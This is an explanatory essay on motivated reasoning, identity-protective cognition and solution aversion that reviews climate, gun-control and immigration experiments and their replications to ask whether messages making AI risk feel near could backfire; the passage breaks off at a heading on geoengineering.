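# Identity-protective cognition, solution aversion and whether messages that make a risk feel near backfire

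## What it means for a message about a near risk to backfire

A proximity message presents a risk as near in time, in place or in the people it affects. "AI could harm your family within a few years" presents the risk as near in time and in the people it affects. A campaigner who sends that sentence to a few thousand American adults will want to know who becomes more concerned after reading it, and whether anyone becomes less concerned. Psychologists have two theories that allow for a drop in concern. Much of the research behind them deals with climate change, because advocates have been trying to make that risk feel near for much longer than they have with AI.

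People in Western countries tend to picture climate change as something that happens to strangers, far away and in the future. Advocates of messages that make it feel closer reason that people will then find it easier to imagine, feel more vulnerable and do more about it. Brügger, Dessai and colleagues (2015), in *Psychological responses to the proximity of climate change*, reviewed studies that had tried this and found no consistent benefit. They argued that such messages can help, have no visible effect or backfire, depending on the reader and what the reader cares about.

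### Reasoning toward a conclusion

In motivated reasoning, a goal shapes how a person seeks, judges or uses evidence. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, distinguished accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer, from directional goals, where a person wants a particular answer. People with an accuracy goal put in more effort and choose the methods they think most appropriate. People with a directional goal search their memory for the facts and rules most likely to produce the answer they want. But on Kunda's account, they reach that answer only if they can build a case for it that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and strong evidence often forces them to accept conclusions they dislike. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, point out that many researchers now use the term "motivated reasoning" only for cases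 where directional goals outweigh accuracy goals.

In an often-cited study from the 1950s, students from two Ivy League colleges watched a film of a football game between their schools and came away with opposite views of the disputed refereeing calls. In *Making Climate-Science Communication Evidence-based*, Kahan attributes this to the students' stake in solidarity with their peers and argues that the same thing happens when people judge climate risks.

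Identity-protective cognition is motivated reasoning whose goal is to keep a person's beliefs in line with those of a group they belong to. Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2007) proposed it in *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition* to explain why white men fear various risks less than women and minorities do. In *Misconceptions, Misinformation, and the Logic of Identity-Protective Cognition*, Kahan (2017) wrote that people credit or dismiss evidence in patterns that match their group's prevailing beliefs. He had tested this claim with an experiment on skin cream and gun control.

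Researchers can define the groups in question by cultural values instead of political party. Cultural cognition is the theory that people judge risks to fit their view of how society should be ordered. Researchers who use the theory measure that view on two scales. One runs from hierarchy, where authority depends on rank and social role, to equality. The other runs from individualism, where people must secure their own well-being, to community, where the group is responsible for it. Kahan reports that hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians tend to hold opposing views of climate change, nuclear power and guns.

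Most of the experiments on proximity messages record party rather than worldview, which is simpler to ask about but cruder. Some conservatives strongly favor climate policy, and Hutmacher and colleagues note that political orientation is a poor predictor of the direction of any bias in this group. Unlike worldview, though, party can influence people through party cues, which are signals from a party's leaders or media about what its supporters think. Bayes, Druckman and Molden (2026), in *Motivated Reasoning and Political Polarization in Opinions about Extreme Weather and Climate*, describe a 2013 experiment on oil drilling in which Republicans rated an argument as weak when it was labeled Democratic and as better when the same argument was labeled Republican. Democrats showed the reverse pattern.

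Solution aversion means doubting that a problem is real or serious because its remedy conflicts with one's values. The remedy is whatever policy or action the message presents, or the audience assumes, as the answer. Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, agreed with earlier writers that Republicans' doubts about climate science are often motivated, but traced the motive to a dislike of the popular solutions and not necessarily of the problem. "The cure can be more immediately threatening than the problem," Campbell said in Duke University's *Duke study sheds light on why conservatives, liberals disagree so vehemently* (2014).

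This yields a prediction that the other theories don't make by themselves. Give two sets of readers the same evidence about the same problem, tell one set that the answer is government regulation and the other that it is a freer market, and then ask everyone whether the problem exists. Logically the remedy should make no difference to the answer. Solution aversion says that it will, and that people who dislike regulation will believe in the problem less when regulation is the cure. (Campbell and Kay ran experiments of this kind on climate change, and on crime, where it was supporters of gun control who turned skeptical.)

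The theories are harder to tell apart in practice. A remedy such as "more regulation" can also suggest which party backs the cause, so a reader who objects to it may be defending a group as much as a value. Leaving the remedy out of the message doesn't solve this, because readers may supply their own. Someone who hears that AI threatens their family may immediately think of a ban or a new federal agency and react to that.

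### Why nearness could push either way

Kunda explains that experimenters create an accuracy goal by raising the stakes of a wrong judgment without making any one conclusion more attractive. A message that makes a risk feel near also raises the stakes, but it makes one conclusion more attractive. If the claim concerns your own children and the next five years, being wrong has serious consequences, but "this is exaggerated" also becomes a much more pleasant answer than "this is true".

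Bayes and colleagues suggest that when people live through extreme weather and climate change has concrete, immediate effects, judging the true risk may come to matter more to them than agreeing with their party. Kunda's review contains some support for the general idea. In a long series of experiments, people read arguments for unwelcome policies such as higher college tuition. Those who expected the policy to affect their own lives remembered more of the arguments than readers with nothing at stake, and were persuaded more by strong arguments and less by weak ones. If nearness works like this, the quality of the arguments in a message about AI should matter more as the danger gets closer.

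Nearness can also make victims easier to identify with. According to Brügger and colleagues, people who are attached to a place and feel connected to those living there are more likely to respond to a threat to it. They add that this attachment varies a great deal. Some people care mainly about their neighborhood, some feel like citizens of the world and may find a global threat more moving than a local one, and some aren't attached to any particular place. A message about a threat to people's families is presumably more likely to move them than one about a threat to their county.

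In 1987 Kunda had people read an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found it less convincing than women who consumed little. Men showed no such difference, though they presumably held the same prior beliefs about caffeine, and even among women the difference appeared only when the article called the health risks serious. So the doubters were the readers who had the most to lose if the article was right. A message that makes a threat feel nearer might likewise make people try harder to resist it.

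That threat was to a woman's health and had nothing to do with her politics. A danger to one's family is about as unwelcome to a Democrat as to a Republican, so self-protective disbelief alone should weaken the response of both. For a message to backfire along partisan lines, the reader's party must already hold a position on the risk that accepting the message would contradict. Bayes and colleagues explain that, for climate change, a personal threat could reaffirm the need for action among Democrats who already endorse it and strengthen the wish to deny the danger among Republicans who were already skeptical. Hutmacher and colleagues consider relevance to a person's identity the most likely precondition for directional reasoning, but acknowledge that nobody has shown it to be the only one. If they are right, a message that makes a risk feel near should pose little threat to readers' identities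 when the parties have not yet taken sides on the topic.

Nor do the two goals exclude each other. Kunda cites a study of arguments for and against raising the drinking age to 21, in which the people who cared most about the issue thought harder about the arguments and were also more one-sided about them. (They held more extreme views at the outset, so the study is only suggestive.)

A third line of thought comes from construal level theory, an account of how distance changes the way people represent things in their minds. People think about distant events in abstract terms and judge them by their values. They think about near events in concrete terms and attend to details such as cost and inconvenience. Brügger and colleagues conclude that nearness could make committed environmentalists less inclined to act, by shifting their attention from their values to the inconvenience of acting. It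 could have the opposite effect on skeptics. *"Proximising" climate change reconsidered*, by Brügger, Morton and Dessai, reports two experiments in which participants led to think of climate change as distant relied more on their skepticism when they judged the risk. Together, these effects might mean that a near message brings the two camps closer.

So there is a reasonable argument for almost any result. Kahan warns that a complicated phenomenon will always have more plausible explanations than true ones, and that communicators should treat an explanation built from known psychological mechanisms as a hypothesis to test.

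### Backfire, polarization and no effect

A message backfires when it leaves a group less concerned, or less supportive of action, than similar people who saw no message. Some authors call this a boomerang effect and others call it backlash. Polarization means that the gap between groups widens, which can happen with or without backfire. In this setting, party is a moderator, a trait of the audience that the size or direction of the message's effect depends on.

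A short formula keeps these apart:

Y = b0 + b1·T + b2·P + b3·T·P

Y is a person's concern. T is 1 for people who read the message and 0 for people who did not. P is party, from 0 for a strong Democrat through 3 for an independent to 6 for a strong Republican. Without the message (T = 0), concern is b0 + b2·P, so b0 is the concern of a strong Democrat and b2 is how much concern changes with each step toward the Republican end. With the message (T = 1), concern is b0 + b1 + (b2 + b3)·P. Subtract one from the other and the effect of the message on a person at position P is

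b1 + b3·P.

A strong Democrat gets b1. Each step to the right adds b3, which may be negative.

Three invented cases show how a message can affect concern about a risk. Suppose concern is measured from 0 to 10 and, without any message, strong Democrats average 7 and strong Republicans 4, a gap of 3 points.

| Invented effect of the message | Strong Democrat (P = 0) | Independent (P = 3) | Strong Republican (P = 6) | Gap after the message |
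|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 − 0.5P | +1.5 | 0 | −1.5 | 6 |
| 1.5 − 0.25P | +1.5 | +0.75 | 0 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 + 0.25P | +0.5 | +1.25 | +2 | 1.5 |

If the message's effect is 1.5 − 0.5P, it backfires among Republicans and the gap doubles. If the effect is 1.5 − 0.25P, the gap also widens, but strong Republicans stay as concerned as they were and everyone else becomes more concerned. A campaigner might be content with that result. If the effect is 0.5 + 0.25P, concern rises everywhere, most of all among Republicans, and the gap halves. It narrows only because Democrats started out more concerned. If the parties had started level, the same message would have left Republicans more concerned than Democrats.

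A negative b3 is therefore not enough to show a backfire, since b3 is negative in both of the first two cases and only one of them contains a backfire. To claim backfire, a researcher has to show that b1 + b3·P is below zero, by more than chance would produce, at some value of P that real people have. The effect is zero at P = −b1/b3, which is 3 in the first case and 6, the end of the scale, in the second. The formula also fits a straight line across the party scale, so it could miss a backfire confined to the most committed Republicans.

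The average effect across a whole sample, which is b1 + b3 times the average of P, can hide opposite effects at the two ends of the scale. In the first case, a sample with an average P of 3 gives 1.5 − 1.5 = 0. A researcher who reports only that figure will conclude that the message did nothing, even though it moved people at the two ends a point and a half in opposite directions. If the sample leans Democratic, with an average P of 2, the same message appears to work, with an average gain of half a point.

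A motive can't be inferred from this arithmetic. The second case could result from identity-protective cognition, from solution aversion, or from Republicans moving less because they found the claim less plausible given what they already believed. Kunda took this last kind of explanation seriously because critics in the 1970s had used it against the whole idea of motivated reasoning. It is also why she needed men in the caffeine study.

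### The group that reads nothing

Detecting backfire requires a no-message control, meaning participants who answer the questions without reading anything first. Many experiments on nearness only compare a near version of a message with a distant one, which shows how the versions differ in effect but not whether either backfires. If Republicans score 4.0 with no message, 4.4 after the near version and 5.0 after the distant one (the numbers are again invented), both versions raised concern, but without the control the near version's lower score could be mistaken for backfire. The comparison can also miss backfire, because two versions that backfire equally will show no difference.

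To test both whether a near message backfires and whether nearness is the cause, an experiment needs a group that sees a near message, a group that sees a distant one and a group that sees none. Brügger and colleagues describe an experiment with posters, some showing a local effect of climate change, such as forest fires or a beetle infestation, and others showing sea levels rising around the world. People who saw a local poster were more willing to address climate change than people who saw no poster, but people who saw the global poster were not. This doesn't establish that the local posters worked better than the global one, because the study never compared them directly, and a statistically significant effect can be barely larger than one that isn't significant.

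Whether a message backfires also depends on which outcome is measured. In one survey that Brügger and colleagues discuss, people who saw climate change as close were more concerned about it, yet people who saw it as distant were more motivated to act. A message about AI could raise concern but lower support for regulation, which would be a backfire only if the campaigner was trying to increase that support.

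Researchers who have looked for backfire with suitable designs have mostly not found it. In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, Guess and Coppock (2018) report three large survey experiments that gave people information against their existing views, under conditions that theory said should favor a backlash, and found none. *Confronting Core Issues* tested deeper convictions by asking participants for the political position they cared about most and then using the language model GPT-3 to write arguments against it. Attitudes hardened only when the arguments were contentious and vitriolic. Bayes and colleagues review a study in which three of eight climate messages lowered Republicans' support for government action, but they judge such results uncommon and say that people who dislike a message more often just dismiss it. As a starting guess about AI, then, the second invented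 case, or something flatter, would be much more likely than the first.

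## The skin cream and gun control experiment on identity-protective cognition

The best-known evidence for identity-protective cognition comes from an experiment in which people had to interpret four numbers in a table. *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017) reports the results from 1,111 American adults who were given the table in the spring of 2013. Some were told that the numbers came from a trial of a cream for skin rashes, and others that the same numbers came from a study of cities that had banned people from carrying concealed handguns. Liberals and conservatives interpreted the skin cream version about equally well. On the gun version, they tended to find the answer their own side would like, and the gap between the two sides was widest among the people who were best with numbers.

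The experiment is useful to anyone planning a message that makes a risk feel near, even though it didn't test nearness, because its question has a right answer. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020) point out in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample* that two people who disagree about the risks of a new technology may both be reasoning well but giving different weight to the harms. Someone who misreads a table has made a mistake, so if people's mistakes line up with their politics, something connected to politics is affecting how they read the table.

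### One table in four versions

Participants in the skin cream group read that researchers had given the cream to some patients and not to others, and had counted after two weeks how many in each group had got better or worse. One version of the results looked like this:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

They then had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better than people who didn't, or more likely to get worse.

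The right way to judge the cream is to compare rates. Of the 298 patients who used it (223 + 75), 74.8% got better, compared with 83.6% of the 128 who did not use it (107 + 21). So the patients who used the cream did worse. Most people notice the 223 first, and two shortcuts then make the cream look effective. Comparing the 223 with the 75 beside it ignores the patients who went without the cream. Comparing it with the 107 below it ignores that more than twice as many patients used the cream as did not. Kahan and his coauthors picked the numbers so that both shortcuts would give the wrong answer.

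Swapping the two column headings reverses both the correct answer and the one the shortcuts suggest. Now 25.2% of the cream users get better, compared with 16.4% of the others, so the cream helps, but the shortcuts suggest that it does harm. The gun control versions used the same four numbers to count cities, with and without a ban, where crime rose or fell over the following year.

| Version | What 223 and 107 count | Answer from the shortcuts | Right answer |
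|---|---|---|---|
| Cream helps | Patients who got worse | Cream harms | Cream helps |
| Cream harms | Patients who got better | Cream helps | Cream harms |
| Ban lowers crime | Cities where crime rose | Ban raises crime | Ban lowers crime |
| Ban raises crime | Cities where crime fell | Ban lowers crime | Ban raises crime |

Each participant saw only one version. A supporter of gun control who gets the version where the ban lowers crime will at first think it shows that bans raise crime, which he didn't expect, so he has a reason to look again. An opponent who gets the same version will have the same first impression, but it fits what he expected, so he has less reason to check it.

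The polling firm YouGov recruited the participants, of whom 36% called themselves Democrats, 28% Republicans and 30% independents. Kahan and colleagues combined party and ideology into a single left-right score. They used nine word problems to measure numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason with quantities. Three of the problems came from the cognitive reflection test, whose puzzles have an obvious but wrong answer. Connor and his coauthors used a similar puzzle: a farmer has 15 sheep and all but 8 die, so how many are left? The average participant in Kahan's study solved 3.7 of the nine problems.

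### How far the partisans diverged

The experiment tested two competing explanations of public disputes about science. One, which the researchers call the science comprehension thesis, is that people disagree because many of them can't follow the evidence. If so, partisan differences should be smaller among more numerate people. If people are instead protecting their place in a group, the differences should be larger among the more numerate, who have the same motive as everyone else and are better able to act on it.

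The problem was so hard that 59% of participants across all four versions got it wrong, more than if they had tossed a coin. On the skin cream versions, even in the top half for numeracy only 48% were right, and only the top tenth did well, at 75%. On the gun control versions, 57% of the top tenth were right.

The researchers used a statistical model to predict how likely a liberal Democrat and a conservative Republican would be to find the right answer if they had solved three of the numeracy problems (low numeracy) or seven (high numeracy). In the gun control versions, low-numeracy partisans were 25 percentage points more likely to find the right answer when it suited their side than when it suited the other side. For high-numeracy partisans, the gap was 45 points. In the skin cream versions, there was no meaningful partisan gap at either level.

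The next table shows the single source of the larger gap. It gives the advantage, in percentage points, that high-numeracy partisans had over low-numeracy partisans with the same politics, with 95% margins of error.

| | Right answer suits the reader's side | Right answer suits the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative Republican | +21 (±16) | +3 (±16) |
| Liberal Democrat | +32 (±20) | +11 (±20) |

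Numeracy helped people when the right answer was one they would like, and made little difference otherwise. The authors infer that numerate partisans did the harder calculation only when the shortcut gave an unwelcome result, and otherwise accepted the shortcut's answer like everybody else. The less numerate also wanted to look again when the result was unwelcome, but mostly couldn't find the better answer. The authors also use this pattern to reject a simpler explanation, that people ignored the table and gave their party's answer. If people had done that, the less numerate would have done just as well as the numerate whenever the party's answer was right.

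In every version in the table, numerate partisans were at least as accurate as less numerate ones, so "clever people twist the facts" is a misleading summary of the result. The numerate partisans' answers were further apart because they caught more of the errors that went against their side.

The partisan gap is clearly above zero at both levels of numeracy (25 ± 10 and 45 ± 14 points). It is 20 points larger among the more numerate, but the margin of error is 16, so the difference could be as small as 4. Seven right answers was also a rare score. The top tenth of this sample is about 110 people, or around 14 for each combination of version and political camp if they were evenly spread. The model's estimate also uses data from the rest of the sample, but the numeracy result in particular still needed replication.

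### Why it might be rational to get the evidence wrong

Kahan and his coauthors don't regard any of this as stupidity. Their argument starts with how a belief about a public risk affects the person who holds it. For example, nothing a woman does as a consumer or voter, or says in an argument, will noticeably change the climate, so a mistaken belief about climate change does her no harm. But if her friends, colleagues and customers all treat the issue as a test of whose side she is on, she could lose their trust, and perhaps some income, by disagreeing with them.

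Suppose, using invented figures, that preventing the harm would be worth a million dollars to her, and that there is one chance in ten million that her being right tips the outcome. Being right is then worth ten cents to her, which is less than almost any social penalty. The authors call reasoning that protects a person's standing in this way "expressively rational", because it expresses who that person is. They add that what is rational for each person can be disastrous when everyone does it, since a democracy in which people read evidence this way will be slow to agree on dangers that threaten them all.

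They conclude that better science education won't settle such disputes and may make people better at defending their group's position. They would instead try to keep positions on factual questions from becoming signs of group membership. They think few positions ever become such signs. Americans are not divided by party over whether antibiotics work or cell phone radiation is harmful, and on questions like these the people who understand science best mostly use that ability to get closer to the truth.

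However, a person's friends punish what she says, and she could say one thing and believe another. The argument therefore explains beliefs only if people find it hard to keep up the pretense or get into the habit of believing what they will have to say. The experiment also depends on such a habit, because participants answered online and none of their friends were watching.

By the same calculation, a near risk might escape the problem if the reader can do something about her own exposure, because being right then becomes valuable to her. Nearness alone leaves the ten cents almost unchanged, since one voter has no more influence over a disaster due in five years than over one due in fifty. For example, a parent who hears that criminals are using AI to imitate children's voices can agree on a password with the family. If she hears that AI may kill everyone within ten years, she can do very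 little alone, so on this argument she has little private reason to judge that risk correctly.

### Replications

Researchers have repeatedly found that partisans judge evidence with a bias, getting more answers right when the right answer suits their side. The claim that numerate partisans show more of this bias needs a separate test, and that effect has mostly failed to replicate.

Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, gave nine problems each to 76 undergraduates at Brown University. The students did better when the right answer matched their politics, but this bias was no stronger among the more numerate. In the paper's summary, Ballarini and Sloman reported a failure to replicate. Only 55 students contributed to the main analysis, and 1% of the sample called themselves conservative. Kahan and Peters replied in *Rumors of the "Non-Replication" of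 the "Motivated Numeracy Effect" are Greatly Exaggerated*, arguing that the study had too little statistical power (the chance of detecting an effect that really exists) to support that claim. They also reported their own successful replication with 1,596 people. Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, summarizes the reply on its website.

Kahan was right about this. Giving each student nine problems helps show how the same student handles different problems, but as Brandt (2017) explained in a guest post for Kahan's group, it doesn't help with comparisons between students, and both politics and numeracy differ between students. The sample included almost no conservatives, so the study couldn't show how conservatives reason. In emails between the researchers, which the statistician Andrew Gelman published, Sloman conceded that he could have used a larger sample with more conservatives,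 but he stood by the report and said the work had left him with less faith in the general rule.

Connor and his coauthors ran the experiment in Europe with immigration in place of gun control. Of their 746 participants, at least 68% were British. Some got the skin cream problem, and the others read about a stricter entry policy that had made radicalization among recent immigrants either more or less common. The researchers measured worldviews on the two cultural cognition scales instead of using party affiliation. On both scales, people's worldviews affected which version of the immigration problem they interpreted correctly. Numeracy didn't strengthen the effect.

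This is weak evidence against the numeracy effect. The researchers ran out of money before reaching the 1,600 participants they had planned for. All participants had spent about ten minutes researching their topic online before they saw the table, which might have made them more careful. The numeracy test was also too easy to pick out the very numerate, since the average score was 5.4 out of 7.

Larger studies followed. For *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), Persson, Andersson and colleagues committed to a plan of analysis before they saw the data. According to *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* (2024), they had 3,000 participants and found no general tendency for numeracy to widen the gap between ideological camps. The 2024 study found no consistent effect in its own data either. Another study from that year, *Motivated reasoning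 about climate change*, found that people's judgments of evidence followed their existing attitudes, but could not settle whether numeracy made a difference.

The best test so far is by Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*. Kahan had suggested that earlier replications failed because their samples were small and unrepresentative, so the researchers recruited 2,355 Americans from AmeriSpeak, a panel randomly sampled to represent the whole country. One of the original authors agreed beforehand that the panel was representative enough. Each participant got a table with the original four numbers, now about one of five disputed policies, on guns, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes.

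Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the right answer suited their political identity. More numerate participants also did better, by almost the same amount whether or not the answer suited them. The slope relating numeracy to accuracy was 0.111 when it did and 0.110 when it didn't. If Kahan's account were right, the second slope should have been close to zero.

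On gun control alone, the pattern was reversed. Participants below the median for numeracy were 19 points more accurate when the answer suited them, while those above it were only 2 points more accurate. The reversal could easily be chance, because the participants were split among five topics and only about 470 saw the gun control table, compared with about 550 in 2013. The estimate for all topics together is much more informative, and it is precise enough to rule out an average effect anywhere near as large as the original.

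Counts of successful and failed replication attempts differ, partly because researchers use "motivated numeracy" to mean different things. In 2020 Connor and his coauthors listed four earlier attempts as successful, including one with 504 Australians on climate change. They said they had also reproduced the effect, by which they meant the partisan bias. Stagnaro and colleagues count only one independent success (the Australian study), six failures and three mixed results. They count Connor's study as a failure because they were looking for the numeracy effect.

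This is mildly good news for campaigners. There is little reason to fear that the most numerate members of a skeptical audience will resist the evidence most. The partisan bias is real, but a difference of about 9 points in how often people read a table correctly is far from a backfire. People could show this bias without becoming less worried about anything, because someone who misreads an unwelcome table may just keep the opinion they already had.

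### Two people who want the truth and still move apart

The partisan bias doesn't prove that anyone was protecting a group. In *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning in Climate Change Preference Formation*, Druckman and McGrath (2019) argued that much of what looks like directional reasoning could come from people who want an accurate answer but start with different beliefs and trust different sources. Partisans differ in both, so they would reach different conclusions even if none of them wanted a particular answer.

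Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a belief on evidence, shows how this works. It can be written with odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose a company announces that its newest AI system is dangerous. Before the announcement, Ana thought there was a 60% chance that such systems were dangerous, and Ben thought there was a 40% chance. Ana trusts the company. She thinks it would issue this warning 80% of the time if the danger were real and 20% of the time if it were not, a ratio of 4. Multiplying her original odds of 3 to 2 by 4 gives 12 to 2, or a probability of 86%. Ben thinks alarming announcements advertise how powerful the product is, and that the company would issue this one 80% of the time whether or not the danger were real. His ratio is 1, so he stays at 40%. The gap between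 them has grown from 20 points to 46.

Ben could even become less worried. Suppose he thinks that companies hide real dangers and talk freely about imaginary ones, so that the chance of a warning is 40% if the danger is real and 60% if it isn't. His odds that the danger is real then fall from 2:3 to 4:9, a probability of 31%. If enough readers were like Ben, an experimenter would record a backfire among people who only wanted to know the truth.

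Prior beliefs could also affect how people read the gun control table, but in a different way. Participants were asked what the numbers showed, and neither Ana's trust nor Ben's changes the arithmetic. But people have to decide whether to check their first impression, and it is sensible to check a surprising result more carefully than an expected one. A person who sincerely expects a ban to reduce crime, and whose first glance suggests the opposite, has good reason to suspect she has made a mistake. If she is numerate, she will find it. This would produce the whole 2013 pattern, including the larger gap among the numerate, even if nobody were protecting a group identity. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand have proposed a similar explanation, in which people who are good at reasoning rely more on their prior beliefs about the topic and not more on their political identity.

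The 2013 data weakly support it. Participants with average politics and average numeracy were 26 points more likely to be right when the table showed that the ban raised crime than when it showed that the ban lowered crime. The authors hadn't predicted this. They suggested that many people across the political range expected a gun ban not to work, so a first impression that it had worked may have made them look again. If so, an expectation not tied to either party shifted accuracy by about as much as partisanship did among the less numerate.

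Stagnaro and his coauthors tried to separate the influence of prior beliefs from that of political identity by asking participants what they already believed about the policy. People were 6 points more accurate when the right answer fitted their prior belief. After the researchers accounted for this, the advantage from a fit with political identity fell only from 9.3 points to 8.1. This counts against the idea that prior beliefs explain the whole advantage. But survey questions measure beliefs imperfectly, and any part of a prior belief that the question missed would appear in the results as an effect of identity.

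### Where the motive would have to show itself

To tell the accounts apart, an experiment would have to change people's motive while keeping their beliefs and trust the same, which is difficult. The Cultural Cognition Project describes an experiment on the Zika virus, a topic on which Americans had no partisan positions. Readers didn't divide along cultural lines when the information was neutral, but they did when it linked Zika to global warming. When it linked Zika to illegal immigration instead, the two camps switched positions. Prior beliefs about the virus can't easily explain the switch. Trust can, because readers of a text that blames immigrants can infer something about who wrote it and may discount the source, as Ben did. The same doubt applies to Kahan's geoengineering experiment, which attached a different remedy to climate change, and to studies of how partisans interpret their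 local weather.

A cleaner experiment would ask people how much they trust a study before they know its result. Someone who reasons like Ana or Ben can predict how far each possible result would change their belief, and should then change it by about that much. Someone with a conclusion to protect will rate the study highly, then lower the rating if the result is unwelcome. Some lowering is legitimate, because an implausible result is a reason to doubt the study, but any more than the amount calculated from Bayes' rule would be evidence of a motive. To test whether that motive concerns the group, the experimenter could also tell a random half of the participants that people from their own side will see their answers. If people are protecting their identity, that half should show more bias. Differences in prior belief and trust would not explain the increase, but the experimenter would need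 to ask participants privately afterwards whether they believe what they said in public.

In *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, the philosophers Glüer and Spectre raise a more basic problem. They ask how motivated reasoning, as Kahan defines it, could produce the numeracy effect. It is a good question, because each step in his explanation looks unbiased. A reader takes a shortcut, as nearly everyone does. If she dislikes the result, she works through the numbers properly and gets the right answer. A motive could affect only her decision whether to check, and someone who checks whatever surprises her would make the same decision.

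Ballarini and Sloman's study offers a clue about that step. Before answering, half of their students had to choose the best interpretation of the data from a list that included the shortcuts and the correct comparison of ratios. Among the more numerate students, the gap between welcome and unwelcome problems was 25 points without the list and 3 points with it. The samples were small, so these figures are only suggestive. But students determined to protect a belief could still have picked a shortcut from the list, and these students mostly didn't. They seem to have been willing to accept an unwelcome answer once they were shown it.

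## Experiments that changed the remedy attached to a problem

In the experiment that made solution aversion well known, Republicans and Democrats read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees during the 21st century, and then read about a policy to address the warming. When the policy was a carbon tax or another government regulation, 22% of the Republicans agreed that temperatures would rise at least that much. When the policy relied on the free market, for instance through new green technology, 55% agreed. The Democrats' answers did not change with the policy. These figures come from Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don’t Like the Solutions*, the university's announcement of the research.

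### Campbell and Kay's four studies

The temperature experiment was the second of four studies that Campbell and Kay published together. In the first, Republicans' doubts about environmental science correlated with a conflict between their values and the usual remedies, but either could have caused the other.

In *Psychological Barriers to Bipartisan Public Support for Climate Policy*, Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) later surveyed about a thousand people to try to explain why the parties disagree about climate policy when most Republicans believe in climate change. Each person was randomly assigned to give their opinion of either a cap-and-trade scheme, in which companies buy and sell a limited number of permits to pollute, or a carbon tax whose proceeds the government gives back. People who believed more firmly in climate change were more likely to support the policy, and belief accounted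 for about 40% of the variation in support among Republicans, compared with 15% among Democrats. This could be because skeptics see no need for a policy, but as Van Boven and colleagues acknowledge, disliking the policy may also lead people to doubt the problem.

Study 2 avoids this problem by assigning the remedy at random, so the difference between 22% and 55% is an effect of the remedy. But researchers can't assign people to a party, and Republicans differ from Democrats in age, religion, where they live and how much they trust the government. Any of these could explain why the remedy affected only one party.

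The question behind the 22% was whether temperatures would rise by at least the stated amount, so a Republican who expected two degrees of warming counted as disagreeing, along with one who expected none. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how many of these Republicans thought climate change was real.

The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. Campbell and Kay's three experiments had between 120 and 188 participants each, and only some of them were Republicans. If a third of the largest sample were Republicans and half of those read each version, each group had about 31 people. With groups that small, a gap of 33 percentage points has a margin of error of about 23, so the true gap could be anything from 10 to 56 points. Small groups also tend to produce exaggerated results. A gap of less than about 24 points would have failed the usual test of statistical significance,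 so the experiment could have detected a true gap of 10 points only by overestimating it more than twofold.

The 33-point difference may be somewhat exaggerated. According to the Climate Advocacy Lab, which summarizes reviews of climate persuasion tests for campaigners, the average message changed the mind of about one person in 43, or roughly 2 points. Comparing two remedies differs from comparing a message with no message, but 33 points would still be extraordinary. Campbell and Kay said larger samples and more specific methods would give a clearer picture.

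The comparison also does not show that regulation made anyone more skeptical, because no group read the forecast without a remedy. Regulation may have put many Republicans off, or the market remedy may have won them over. A campaigner should leave regulation out of the message if the first explanation is right, but would do better to include the market remedy if the second is.

Study 3 examined air pollution that damages people's lungs, and again found that the remedy explained part of Republicans' skepticism. Study 4 tested whether liberals do the same thing, using violent home break-ins as the problem and either looser or tighter gun laws as the proposed remedy. When the remedy was looser laws, supporters of gun control were more likely to play down how often such break-ins happen.

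This result matters because it counts against the idea that conservatives are simply more hostile to science. It also shows that a remedy can affect belief in a danger that is close to home. A break-in happens in the victim's own house, and bad air harms the reader's own lungs, yet in both experiments people judged the problem partly by its politics. (Neither experiment included a more distant version of the danger, so they can't show whether nearness makes the remedy matter more or less.)

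But Study 4 has a weakness that the temperature experiment mostly avoids. The usual argument for looser gun laws is that householders need to defend themselves, which is more persuasive when break-ins are common. A reader who knows this has good reason to suspect that someone arguing for looser laws is exaggerating the number of break-ins. She may doubt the number because she distrusts the person giving it, rather than because she finds the remedy threatening.

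### Remedies for problems that neither party owned

Climate change and guns were already partisan issues when Campbell and Kay studied them, so their participants arrived with opinions, and often with a remedy in mind. In *Solution spillover*, Kafka, Campbell and Kay (2025) ran four experiments on issues on which the parties did not yet differ. When they paired these issues with liberal or conservative remedies, partisan gaps appeared in what they call issue salience, which means how important or concerning people find an issue and how much attention they think it deserves.

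Kafka and colleagues attribute these gaps to solution aversion and to solution attraction, in which people exaggerate a problem because they like the remedy. Both widen the gap between parties, but only solution aversion could make a message backfire. A campaigner might still regret a remedy that attracts only Democrats if the issue becomes one that Democrats care about and Republicans don't.

These experiments are the closest model for a risk that has only recently become a political issue. They suggest that the first remedies people hear about may influence whether the parties divide over it.

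Tests in other domains found similar results, though some are less clear. In Brookfield's thesis, *Motivated disbelief in immigration policy*, people read about the harm that undocumented immigrants suffer in the United States. Conservatives played down the harm when the proposed policy went against their ideology. In an experiment with 438 Americans during the COVID-19 pandemic, conservatives were more dismissive of the risks of the virus when the text emphasized government regulation. When it emphasized market solutions, liberals became less willing to support emergency authorization of vaccines, which shows opposition to a remedy rather than doubt about the problem.

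These are all conceptual replications, which test the same idea with new topics and materials. They make it more likely that remedies affect belief in general, but they can't confirm the 33-point gap. Confirming the gap would take a direct replication with the original text and several hundred Republicans.

### Geoengineering

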